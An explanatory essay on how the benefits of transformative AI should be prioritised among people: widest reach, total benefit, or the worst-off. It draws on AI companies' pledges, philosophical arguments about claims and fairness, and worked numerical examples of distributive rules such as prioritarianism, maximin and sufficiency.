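# Who should benefit first from transformative AI: reaching the most people, doing the most good, or helping the worst-off

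## What promises to share AI's benefits leave undecided

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to bring AI's gains to people whom markets would reach late or not at all. AI companies, charitable foundations and governments have promised it for about ten years, usually by saying that AI should benefit everyone. They have rarely said who should benefit first, though limited money, computing power and staff mean that some people must benefit before others. The question matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

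Suppose a foundation has enough computing power and engineers for one large AI project. It could build a free health assistant for anyone with a phone. It could look for a better heart drug, which would add more years of healthy life than any other option. Or it could look for a drug against a parasitic disease that occurs only in very poor villages.

Comparing these requires a unit of benefit. The benefit that matters in the end is well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it, but nobody can measure that directly. In health, the usual substitute is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Say a woman falls ill at 40 with a disease that researchers rate at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). She dies of it at 50, when she could have expected to reach 80. Ten years at 0.2 make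 2 DALYs and the thirty lost years make 30 more, so a drug that prevented her case would have averted 32 DALYs.

With invented figures, the foundation's options might look like this:

| Project | People helped | DALYs averted per person | DALYs averted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health assistant | 100,000,000 | 0.001 (about nine hours) | 100,000 |
| Heart drug | 100,000 | 4 | 400,000 |
| Parasite drug | 50,000 | 4 | 200,000 |

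The foundation builds the assistant if it follows the rule of widest distribution, that as many people as possible should receive a share. It chooses the heart drug on the total-benefit view, the utilitarian rule of choosing the largest sum of gains whoever receives them. Neither rule favors the parasite drug. The case for that drug is that the villagers were much worse off than the heart patients to begin with, and that a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is, which philosophers call the priority view. The priority view does not settle the choice by itself, because the parasite drug has half as many patients. It comes out ahead of the heart drug only if a year for a villager weighs more than twice as much as a year for a heart patient.

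People often confuse the priority view with diminishing returns, the idea that each further unit of a resource tends to add less well-being than the one before. An extra thousand dollars can transform the life of someone who lives on five hundred a year, but a banker would hardly notice it. This gives a utilitarian a good reason to send money to the poor, even without special concern for the worst-off. It doesn't help in choosing between the two drugs, because the table already counts gains in health, four years for each patient. Anyone who still prefers the villagers needs another reason.

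### Why it matters who comes first

The foundation's choice of which project to support first matters even if AI gets cheaper every year and the foundation can turn to the others later, because some people will die before then. *Beneficial Deployments*, a page on which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its charitable work, includes estimates that poor-quality care in low- and middle-income countries contributes to roughly 5 million deaths a year, and that another 3.6 million people die because they never reach care. If an AI tool could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year's delay would mean about 86,000 deaths that the tool could have prevented.

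Early gains can also compound. If one region's economy grows by 5% a year for ten years while another's grows by 2%, the first becomes about a third richer relative to the second, and that relative gain remains even if both then grow at the same rate. Anthropic similarly warns on its *Policy* page that a few companies or countries could lock in advantages and leave others behind. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the most thorough survey of benefit sharing, describes a mechanism specific to AI. Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, so whoever has the best models can make the best data and use it to train even better models.

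It is uncertain how far early gains compound. Dennis and colleagues also point out that software spreads more easily than physical technology, which should help latecomers. And the compounding argument for serving the poor first can also support the opposite order, in which whoever will produce the fastest growth or the quickest discoveries is served first and a larger total is shared later. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, acknowledge that moving key resources away from the leading developers could slow progress and so delay its benefits.

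As for waiting until supply catches up, OpenAI wrote nearly a decade after its founding that it could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted, and that it had to limit use and run its systems slowly. More chips would ease that shortage, but not shortages of the people and facilities needed to put AI's results to use. A new drug needs trial sites with patients, nurses and laboratories, and a diagnosed patient needs someone who can provide treatment. By Anthropic's figures, sub-Saharan Africa carries over a quarter of the world's disease burden but has 3% of its health workforce, so two good projects there may well compete for the same nurses.

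### The wording of the promises

In 2017, a conference at Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for AI. One of them, the Shared Benefit Principle, reads in full, "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." This almost exactly matches the definition of widest distribution above. It sets no minimum size for the benefit and doesn't specify who should benefit first.

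*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to the Asilomar principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the principle implied consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results, and worried that such reasoning could license severe harm to a few for a net gain in happiness. That is a fair worry about the total-benefit view, but it fits the Asilomar principle less well, because the principle concerns how many people benefit, not the sum of their benefits. The heart drug has four times the assistant's total and would still lose. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted an addition making clear that people should benefit whatever they can afford. This would remove the price barrier but would not give the poor priority. Perhaps most usefully, the AI researcher Susan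 Craw took the plural "technologies" to mean that the whole collection should benefit many people, though no single technology has to. On her reading, the parasite drug is acceptable as one item among many, but the principle then gives no guidance on which item to fund next.

In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible." "Widely" concerns how many people benefit, while "evenly" concerns the size of their shares, which critics could have checked. The company's 2018 charter omits "evenly" and commits it to "broadly distributed benefits" and to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity."

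OpenAI also states in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must act in another's interest, as a trustee does, but a duty to eight billion people doesn't settle how to divide the benefits among them. Taken literally, "benefits all" requires that everybody gain something, which is stricter than the Asilomar wording, but a world in which a few gain enormously and the rest gain a little would still meet it. The one limit on such inequality concerns power, which OpenAI undertakes not to help "unduly concentrate".

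OpenAI restated its aims twice in 2026. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the goal was to put truly general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which is again the aim of reaching the most people. He also wrote that present decisions "can help maximize the good". Read strictly, that phrase expresses the total-benefit view, though he seems to have meant it loosely. Under the heading of universal prosperity, he hoped that "everyone can have an excellent life", which is closer to a third kind of aim, a threshold that everyone should reach. Altman did not say which aim should take priority when they conflict.

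In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki promised to distribute AI's benefits "as widely as possible" and named as a goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s, and granted that many of electricity's benefits reached people unevenly. A personal AGI would also spread unevenly, reaching villagers last even if it were offered to everyone on the same day. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and one study they cite, of Sub-Saharan Africa, found 47% of urban residents online compared with 12% of rural residents.

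Figures about users can hide whether AI benefits the worst-off. OpenAI (2026) reported in its public policy agenda that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, in line with the global workforce. But the great majority of the world's workers earn less than that, and the under-$100,000 group includes both comfortable professionals and the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The figure is evidence of reach, but it doesn't show how many of the poorest people are users.

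Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it is working "to ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". The first aim is about reach. The second does not specify whether a challenge's size depends on the number of people affected, the total loss, or how badly off the sufferers are. Google's *AI Principles* include a test that compares total benefits with risks, under which the company develops applications whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This test separates acceptable projects from unacceptable ones but does not rank the acceptable ones, which would presumably include the assistant and both drugs.

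In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay, the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, wants everyone to have access to AI's opportunities. He leaves open which economic models would let everyone thrive, and argues that technologists should not settle such questions alone.

Anthropic comes closest to naming the worst-off. It wants AI's benefits "broadly shared" and picks its fields of work for "the greatest combination of near-term tractability and humanitarian benefit", which is roughly the total-benefit view with allowance for what is feasible. Within the life sciences, though, it concentrates on "the diseases and patients the market tends to overlook", including both neglected tropical diseases and rare diseases. A child in Zurich with a rare genetic disorder is badly off in health alone, while a farmer in Chad with a parasite is badly off in both health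 and income. "The worst-off" means the people with the lowest well-being on a stated measure. Being overlooked by drug companies is not a measure of well-being, so the two patients cannot be ranked until someone states one.

Anthropic has also had to choose whom to help first. In May 2026 it and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility, "in areas where markets alone will not" extend AI's benefits. Quartz (2026) reported that the foundation brings grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic brings usage credits for Claude and technical staff. Around 4.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries lack essential health services. Splitting the commitment equally among them would provide about one cent per person per year, even with nothing left for education or jobs. For research on overlooked diseases, the partners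 chose to start with polio, HPV (the virus behind most cervical cancer) and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Anthropic noted that HPV causes roughly 350,000 deaths a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries, which is relevant both to doing the most good and to helping the worst-off. The announcement doesn't compare these diseases with the ones the partners passed over, though Anthropic says it intends to publish its reasoning as the work goes on.

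Companies already decide part of how humanity divides its wealth whenever they set a price, cap usage or choose which disease to work on. Altman and Hassabis can still both reasonably say that a company should not make that decision alone, and it would be unfair to expect a mission statement to specify who gets what. Vague wording also lets people with different ethics support the same mission.

### What can be shared, and for what reason

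Promises also differ in what would be shared. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of sharing, and the form partly determines who benefits first.

Donors can share the computing power, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods needed to develop AI. States could pool computing power much as they pool funds for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Those developers would gain first, and other citizens would gain from what they build, such as tools in local languages or for regional diseases. These benefits may never reach other citizens, however, because trained people leave. Reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

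Sharing access to finished systems is quicker. A company can offer a free version, publish a model for anyone to download, or charge less in poorer countries, which Clare and colleagues call region-based pricing. These options favour people who already have a device, a connection and some idea of what to ask.

Money is the most flexible form, and the only one that could go straight to the people most in need. The best-known proposal is *The Windfall Clause*, also from GovAI, under which AI firms would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. This is plausible because a firm that does not yet know whether it will win can promise a share of the winnings fairly cheaply. The psychologist Joshua Greene made a similar point about the Asilomar principle, that people were agreeing "before we know who really has it" that the technology would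 not be a private good. But such a promise fixes only the size of the fund, and its trustees could still spend the money on the assistant, the heart drug or the parasite drug.

Some schemes for sharing money do specify who comes first. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policies on labour, welfare and tax and favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. In the usual design, people with the lowest incomes receive the most. But governments normally run such schemes for their own residents, and most of the world's poorest people live in countries with little AI income to tax.

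All of these forms face the objection that markets will deliver the benefits anyway. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, as Clare and colleagues note, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. A donor should therefore count additionality, the part of a benefit that would not have come about without the donor's choice. Additionality may be small for the assistant, because companies want a hundred million users, and larger for helping villagers with parasites, which earns nobody much money. The objection is therefore stronger against widest distribution than against the priority view.

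Donors' reasons for sharing AI also conflict. Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for it: inclusive growth and development in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical advantage. The geopolitical motive can serve good ends, such as rewarding countries that adopt safety standards or making a dangerous race less attractive. But a government that shares AI to win partners will begin with the countries whose support it needs, and may threaten to withdraw access to keep them compliant.

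The other two motives are altruistic, but they favour different recipients. A donor who wants development aims to help poor people, wherever they live. Self-determination, as the report uses the term, is mainly a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own people's values and needs. A national computing centre in the capital could strengthen that capacity even if the poorest villages gained nothing from it for years.

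## Settling who has a claim to benefit

A foundation that pays for the parasite drug might be giving the villagers a gift or something it owes them. If it passes someone over, it wrongs her only if she has a claim to the drug. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, take this sense of "claim" from the philosopher John Broome. It means a duty owed to the person herself, which is more than a good reason to help her.

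In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), two philosophers at Google DeepMind writing in their own names, make the fullest case that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI. By "materially" they mean that a person receives goods or services, whether directly, through a public service or as a share of the revenue. An opportunity alone is not enough, so a health assistant that is free to anyone with a phone does not benefit a woman who has no phone and nobody to use one for her.

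Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and the method spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar device in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Most people would think the Chamberlens behaved badly. It is harder to say exactly whom they wronged, and the answer differs across Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments.

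### Five arguments for a universal claim

According to the human-rights argument, everyone has a right to certain basics, such as food, shelter, health care and education. People who lack these basics therefore have a claim to a technology if it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure them. By this argument, the Chamberlens wronged the women who needed forceps to survive. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) also includes a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits", but the argument relies only on the right to basics.

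Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that these duties fall first on governments, but that when governments fail, they pass to whoever is able to help, including inventors. This is convincing as a case for a duty to help, but it less clearly creates a claim to AI, since a rich company could pay for school meals instead. They answer that technology often gets round the obstacles that hold up aid and political reform, as mobile phones did in poor countries. AI may do this less well where a diagnosis is useless without a nurse and a supply of medicine, and they grant that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's human rights. Everybody holds these rights, but only people who lack the basics have a claim on this ground, and it ends once they have them. The minimum can rise, though, as technology makes better health and schooling possible.

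The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Its strong form is act consequentialism, which says everyone must always bring about the best results they can. Many philosophers reject that as too demanding and too ready to trade one person's interests for another's. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle, that someone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it. Advanced AI costs a great deal to build, but they reply that the cost is small relative to the good it could do. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost to the giver always matters. Once a company has trained a model, serving more people costs only the extra computing power and support. But a company that expected to give everything away might never have built the model.

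A more serious problem is that doing the most good need not give everyone a share. The strong form selects the heart drug, which helps 100,000 people and leaves out nearly everyone else. The weak form would allow any of the foundation's three projects. A general duty to do good also isn't obviously a duty to any particular person, so it may not create claims in Broome's sense.

The third argument starts from luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If so, fortunate people should help to correct the unfairness, and technology is a powerful way to do so. Critics, including followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, can accept that the child's position is terrible and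 still deny that strangers have a duty to change it. On their view, duties of justice arise only when people have wronged someone or share institutions with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and they also appeal to their argument about institutions, which doesn't rest on luck alone.

The luck argument has been described as global and uncapped. It is uncapped, because it applies for as long as birthplace shapes people's prospects, even if nobody is poor. But it does not support a share for everyone. A banker's daughter in Zurich has already had good luck, and giving her and a villager the same benefit would leave the gap between them as wide as before.

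The knowledge argument does include her. AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics and science, and on text and data that the public produced. Under a long-standing norm of science, people who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. Developers can do this by publishing research, but some findings are dangerous to publish, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think investing in people's education and health can be a fuller return. They add that teachers, miners and taxpayers are contributing to AI now, and that wages and public spending may not fully repay them.

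Nozick's best-known objection applies here. Nobody has to pay for a benefit that arrives whether or not they asked for it, just as a commuter who enjoys a street musician owes the musician nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do not receive public knowledge passively but gather and process it on an industrial scale to make money. They also reply that Nozick was discussing obligations that others may enforce by coercion, which leaves room for a moral debt that nobody may collect by force. The first reply is better. In the second, they concede a lot, because a debt that nobody may enforce cannot by itself justify a tax.

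It is also doubtful that everyone has contributed, since small children and the people of remote islands may not have. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the practical way to repay all the contributors is to benefit everybody. They also mention the older idea, found in Thomas Paine, that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, which would give the islanders a claim even if they contributed nothing. Under either argument, the claim does not depend on need. If returns should match contributions, a well-paid programmer whose code helped to train a model has a stronger claim than the villager with the parasite.

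The last of the five arguments concerns the world economy. Many philosophers think that a country's laws must treat its citizens fairly because citizens cooperate under them, face punishment for breaking them and cannot easily opt out. Much of this is also true of global trade and finance. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the present system unjust even by modest standards, citing 650 million hungry people, 150 million stunted children and trade rules that often protect industries in rich countries. Technology companies profit from the system and have unusual power to offset its effects.

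Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that unfair trade rules should be made fairer and place the first responsibility on rich countries, but they think it spreads to others when governments don't act. How much people can claim as a result depends on which principle of global justice is right. The claim ends at a decent minimum if that is all justice requires, but it goes further if inequalities must benefit the worst-off, as John Rawls proposed for a single society. In both cases, the claim belongs mainly to people whom the system treats badly.

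The banker's daughter is therefore a useful test. Her rights are secure, her luck was good and the economic rules suit her, so only one of the five arguments, the one from knowledge, clearly gives her a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say they have no single decisive argument and rely on the combined weight of several. That works well for the villager, whose claim nearly all the arguments support, but fewer of them support a claim for literally everyone.

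The arguments also differ on who should benefit first. The rights argument puts people below the minimum first, which favours the parasite drug. The knowledge argument requires some return to everyone, so it gives more support to the assistant. None of the five arguments determines how much each person should get or the full order in which people should benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list factors that affect how much people can claim, including how severe their need is, how much they could benefit and what they have contributed in the past, but they do not say how to weigh these factors.

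### Compensation for risk

A better reason for including everybody may be that AI could harm everybody. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider AI that far exceeds human abilities and might destroy humanity if it goes wrong. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm, most clearly in the case of human extinction.

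This gives the banker's daughter a claim too, and meeting her basic needs does not cancel it. Her claim could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a project carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A ten-year-old with 60 years left would face an expected loss of 0.6 years, or about seven months. The health assistant, at nine hours per person, would offset about one six-hundredth of that loss.

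An 80-year-old with eight years left would face an expected loss of only about a month, so compensation in years of life would favour the young over the old and would not specifically help the poor. Compensation in money could even favour the rich if it were based on what people would accept for running the risk, because a poor family would usually accept less.

Bostrom and colleagues ask only that everyone alive at the transition get some share, without going into such calculations, and they address people who already accept norms of fairness. They also warn that making innovators pay for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments. The girl gets her compensation only if the gamble succeeds, and a share in that success doesn't amount to consent, since nobody asked her whether to take the gamble.

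### Strong claims and weak claims

If everyone has some claim and the villager's is stronger, the foundation could follow Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann explain this with two examples about money. In the first, Anna and Beta have jointly produced something worth 20, Anna by working one day a week and Beta by working three. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Beta should get 15 and Anna 5. In the second, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong because both are debts, but they differ in amount. Romeo should pay half of each, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

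Claims to AI's benefits can be of either type. A claim based on human rights resembles Abram's, because a definite amount would satisfy it. A claim based on contributions to knowledge is more like Anna's, because it is for a share of a common product, and the size of that share depends on what others put in.

Broome adds that "weaker claims require some satisfaction", as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him. This is an objection to giving everything either to the worst-off or to whoever would gain most. With a divisible good such as money, the foundation could easily follow Broome by giving larger sums to people with stronger claims. But some goods can't usefully be divided, since half a drug-discovery project may produce no drug. For these, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have a better chance of winning.

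Suppose the choice is between the parasite drug and the assistant, and each villager's claim is three times as strong as each phone user's. A lottery weighted only by the strength of individual claims would give the drug three chances in four, even though phone users outnumber villagers by 2,000 to one. If every person's claim also added to their group's chances, the assistant would win more than 99% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the lottery takes account of how many people are in each group. The figure of three is also a guess, and *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* (Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, 2015) argues that calculating the right weights is almost impossible.

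Broome's kind of fairness is also purely comparative. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he accepts that people with equal claims have received perfectly fair treatment even if they each get "none at all". A company that destroyed its only stock of a drug would treat all the patients fairly in this sense. Broome thinks that people ought to satisfy claims, but for moral reasons other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann would rather make satisfying claims part of fairness itself. On their account, the distributor must first satisfy as much as possible of what people can claim outright, and then keep as close to the right proportions as that allows.

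### What inventors may keep

Inventors have claims too. The article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Two of the arguments for sharing also support inventors' claims. If people should not suffer for bad luck, perhaps they may keep what they gain by effort and skill. And if returns should follow contributions, those who contribute most should get most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept all this, and hold that inventors may receive more than others but may not keep the whole benefit.

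Libertarians defend a stronger right, arguing that people own themselves and therefore own what they make. On this view, an inventor who keeps a discovery private takes nothing from anyone, because it would not exist without the inventor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that property differs from self-ownership because it obliges others to keep off, and it is hard to see how one person's act could impose that duty on everyone else. The forceps case supports their reply. Palfijn arrived at a similar device independently, so the Chamberlens were not its only possible source. Their secrecy left him free to use his invention, whereas a permanent exclusive right would have stopped him.

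Even the libertarian view allows voluntary sharing, such as the pledges in *The Windfall Clause*. Under these pledges, companies would keep their ordinary profits and most of their extraordinary ones, and large payments would begin only when a company's profits reached a level such as 1% of the world's economic output.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, argue for wide access without giving inventors any special duty to provide it. They start with extreme deprivation, which most theories of justice condemn when people have neither chosen nor deserved it. They then add two harms that slow diffusion can do to people who are not poor. It can give those who have a technology unjust political power over those who don't, and it can exclude people from economic life. Their example is a series of biomedical enhancements that together improve thinking,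 communication and coordination. If most people had them and built more complex ways of working together, those without them would become disabled, even if they had been comfortable before. AI could plausibly have a similar effect on people who cannot use it.

Buchanan and colleagues propose a treaty organisation, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to deal with monopoly prices. It would warn a company, first privately and then publicly, that its product was spreading too slowly. If nothing changed, it could authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make the product without the owner's permission, in particular countries for about one to ten years. The owner would keep its rights everywhere else. The institute would pay the owner a "fair price", more than nothing but less than the full monopoly value. Paying nothing would discourage inventions, especially those for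 the poor, while paying the full value would reward the pricing that caused the problem. Buchanan and colleagues admit that no theory of justice yields one correct figure.

They prefer their proposed institute to a plan by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in which an international fund would pay drug companies according to how much disease their products prevent. They argue that companies would not trust governments to keep paying. In 1970 rich countries pledged to work towards giving 0.7% of national product in aid, but 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded that level. The same doubt applies to the institute, which would also depend on government money, though they expect it to need less.

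Compulsory licences suit drugs better than AI. A chemist can often copy a pill from its patent, but the most valuable parts of an AI system are usually trade secrets, and running it takes scarce chips. The institute could pay extra for a company's cooperation, but it could not supply clinics or electricity. It is also unclear whom the institute would help first, because Buchanan and colleagues leave open whether deprivation should take priority over political and economic exclusion. They include both partly because rich countries are more likely to support a treaty that also addresses their own citizens' worries.

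### Whether governments may put their own citizens first

Many philosophers think that a state owes more to its own people than to foreigners. It taxes its people and makes them obey its laws, so it owes them fair terms in return, but it does neither to a farmer in Chad. That justifies some priority for citizens, though the farmer still has some claim. Even Thomas Nagel, who limits the demands of equality to people who share a state, accepts "some minimal concern" for anyone facing starvation or early death from easily preventable disease.

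A government can give its own citizens strong priority and still have reason to spend money abroad. Suppose it counts one healthy year for a citizen as equal to ten for foreigners. If the same money would buy one year at home or fifty abroad, it should spend the money abroad. Only an absolute priority, under which any gain to a citizen outweighs any gain to a foreigner, would require spending at home however much more the money could do abroad, and the argument from taxes and laws falls far short of justifying that.

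The case for excluding foreigners would become even weaker if AI made a country extremely rich. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state that could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its national income. Giving that 0.1% rather than nothing would make an enormous difference, though raising the share to 10% might matter little.

By default, public money from AI will probably stay in the country that collects it. As *The Windfall Clause* notes, taxes mainly benefit that country's citizens. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be for the government's share of AI profits to fund payments worth 11% of American national income. If the government captured about 15% of those profits, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI. If it captured 33%, they would have to be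 3.2 times as productive. Nayebi deliberately leaves open who should receive the money, but a national treasury would normally pay it to residents.

Sharing AI to win allies needs a different defence. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares it to foreign aid, as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China. A government might justify favouring an ally as a way to protect its own citizens, but that would not show that people in the allied country have stronger claims than people elsewhere.

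The argument from taxes and laws also applies only to governments. A private foundation in Switzerland does not tax or police anyone, so it cannot use that argument to put a sick child in Zurich ahead of the farmer in Chad.

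## The possible rules, and what each does with the same resources

A foundation that knows who has a claim must still decide how to divide its resources, and several rules could guide it. To compare them, suppose 300 people fall into three groups of 100, with lifetime well-being of 40, 60 and 80 points, where zero is a life with no well-being. The foundation can afford one of three programmes. Programme W helps everyone a little, T helps only the top group, and P helps only the bottom group.

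| | Bottom group | Middle group | Top group | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| W | 43 | 63 | 83 | 900 |
| T | 40 | 60 | 92 | 1,200 |
| P | 48 | 60 | 80 | 800 |

It makes sense that T produces the most, because people who are already well off often live near good hospitals and can make full use of a new treatment.

The next table gives five rules as formulas, where w₁ to wₙ are the well-being levels of the n people after the programme has taken effect.

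| Rule | What the foundation maximises | Programme chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Widest distribution | number of people whose w is higher than it would have been | W |
| Total-benefit view | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | T |
| Priority view | g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g(w) = w¹⁻ᵉ ÷ (1 − e), or log w when e = 1 | T or P, depending on e |
| Maximin | the lowest of w₁ … wₙ | P |
| Sufficiency view | number of people whose w reaches a threshold | depends on the threshold |

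Widest distribution gives W a score of 300 and the other two 100 each. The size of the gains doesn't affect the score, so W would still rank first if it gave everyone a hundredth of a point. This is the only one of the five rules that requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, since the other four can rank the outcomes using only the final states.

The total-benefit view ranks T first, W second and P last. If the foundation moved ten points from each person in the top group to each person in the bottom group, leaving the two groups at 70 and 50, the total would stay at 18,000 and a utilitarian would see no improvement.

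### Giving more weight to gains at the bottom

People who hold the priority view would welcome that transfer. They accept what economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better if the transfer loses none of it, narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), this principle separates the priority view from utilitarianism.

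To satisfy it, the foundation converts each person's well-being into a score before adding up. The conversion, g in the table, must rise with well-being but more and more slowly, so that a point gained at 40 adds more to the score than a point gained at 80. Many functions do this. The table uses one that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 to measure income inequality. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, explain how later researchers applied it to well-being. At e = 0 the formula reduces to the plain sum, and larger values of e give more priority to the worse off.

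At e = 0.5, g(w) is twice the square root of w. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the foundation can work with the square root itself. Programme P raises each person in the bottom group from √40, about 6.325, to √48, about 6.928. That is a gain of 0.604 each, or 60.4 for the hundred of them. The same calculation for all three programmes gives these results:

| Strength of priority | W | T | P | Best |
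|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 (plain sum) | 900 | 1,200 | 800 | T |
| e = 0.5 (square root) | 59.0 | 64.7 | 60.4 | T |
| e = 1 (logarithm) | 15.8 | 14.0 | 18.2 | P |

Each row uses a different scale, so values can only be compared within a row. T still ranks first at e = 0.5, so a foundation can sincerely give priority to the worst-off yet spend its whole budget on the top group.

The crossover comes at about e = 0.6. Adler and Treich (2015) show in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that if one person is K times as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts Kᵉ times as much. The top group is twice as well off as the bottom group, so K is 2. T gives each person 1.5 times as many points as P does, so P needs a weight of 1.5 to match T, and 2ᵉ reaches 1.5 when e is 0.585. The exact crossover is slightly higher, about 0.60, because the bottom group's weight falls as P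 makes that group better off.

Either T or P beats W at every value of e, even though W helps everybody and might seem the natural compromise between the largest total and the greatest help for the worst-off. W comes second when e is below about 0.4 or above about 0.7. The ranking depends on the figures. If W gave everyone 3.5 points instead of 3, it would win at e = 0.5 with a score of 68.7.

Engineers use the same formula, which they call alpha fairness, to divide things like network capacity. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes it as perhaps the best-known way of combining fairness with efficiency. When the parameter equals 1, engineers call the rule proportional fairness, and it entered their field through work on communication networks in 1997.

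### Looking at the worst-off alone

As e grows, the bottom group's weight grows without limit. At e = 10, a small gain to someone at 40 counts about a thousand times as much as the same gain to someone at 80. Maximin is at the far end of this range and ranks options only by the lowest level anyone ends up with. That level is 48 under P, 43 under W and 40 under T, so the foundation chooses P. Maximin ranks T equal to doing nothing, although T would add 1,200 points.

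Maximin cannot choose between programmes if none of them can reach the worst-off people. If there were a fourth group, at 20 points, living in a war zone where the foundation could not work, the lowest level would be 20 whatever the foundation did, and all three programmes would tie. This would be a common problem in practice, because almost any programme leaves out someone even worse off than the people it helps.

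A refinement called leximin solves this. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024) defines it by listing everyone's well-being from lowest to highest under each option and comparing the lists from the bottom up. The option with the higher level at the first difference wins. The people in the war zone are at 20 on every list, so the comparison moves to the next group, and P wins again. Leximin also ranks T above doing nothing, because the two lists match until the top group, which is better off under T.

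Leximin still forbids trading a loss at the bottom for any gain higher up. Suppose a side effect of T took a millionth of a point from each person in the bottom group. The foundation would then have to reject T and do nothing, even if T gave each person in the top group a thousand points. Under the priority view, such a small loss would make almost no difference.

### Counting the people who have enough

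The sufficiency view has the simplest formula after widest distribution, but the most erratic results. With a threshold of 45, the middle and top groups already have enough. P lifts the bottom group to 48, while W lifts it only to 43, so the foundation chooses P. With a threshold of 62, it chooses W because W lifts the middle group from 60 to 63. A threshold of 90 would favour T. With a threshold of 50, no programme lifts any group above the threshold, so the foundation has no reason to fund any of them.

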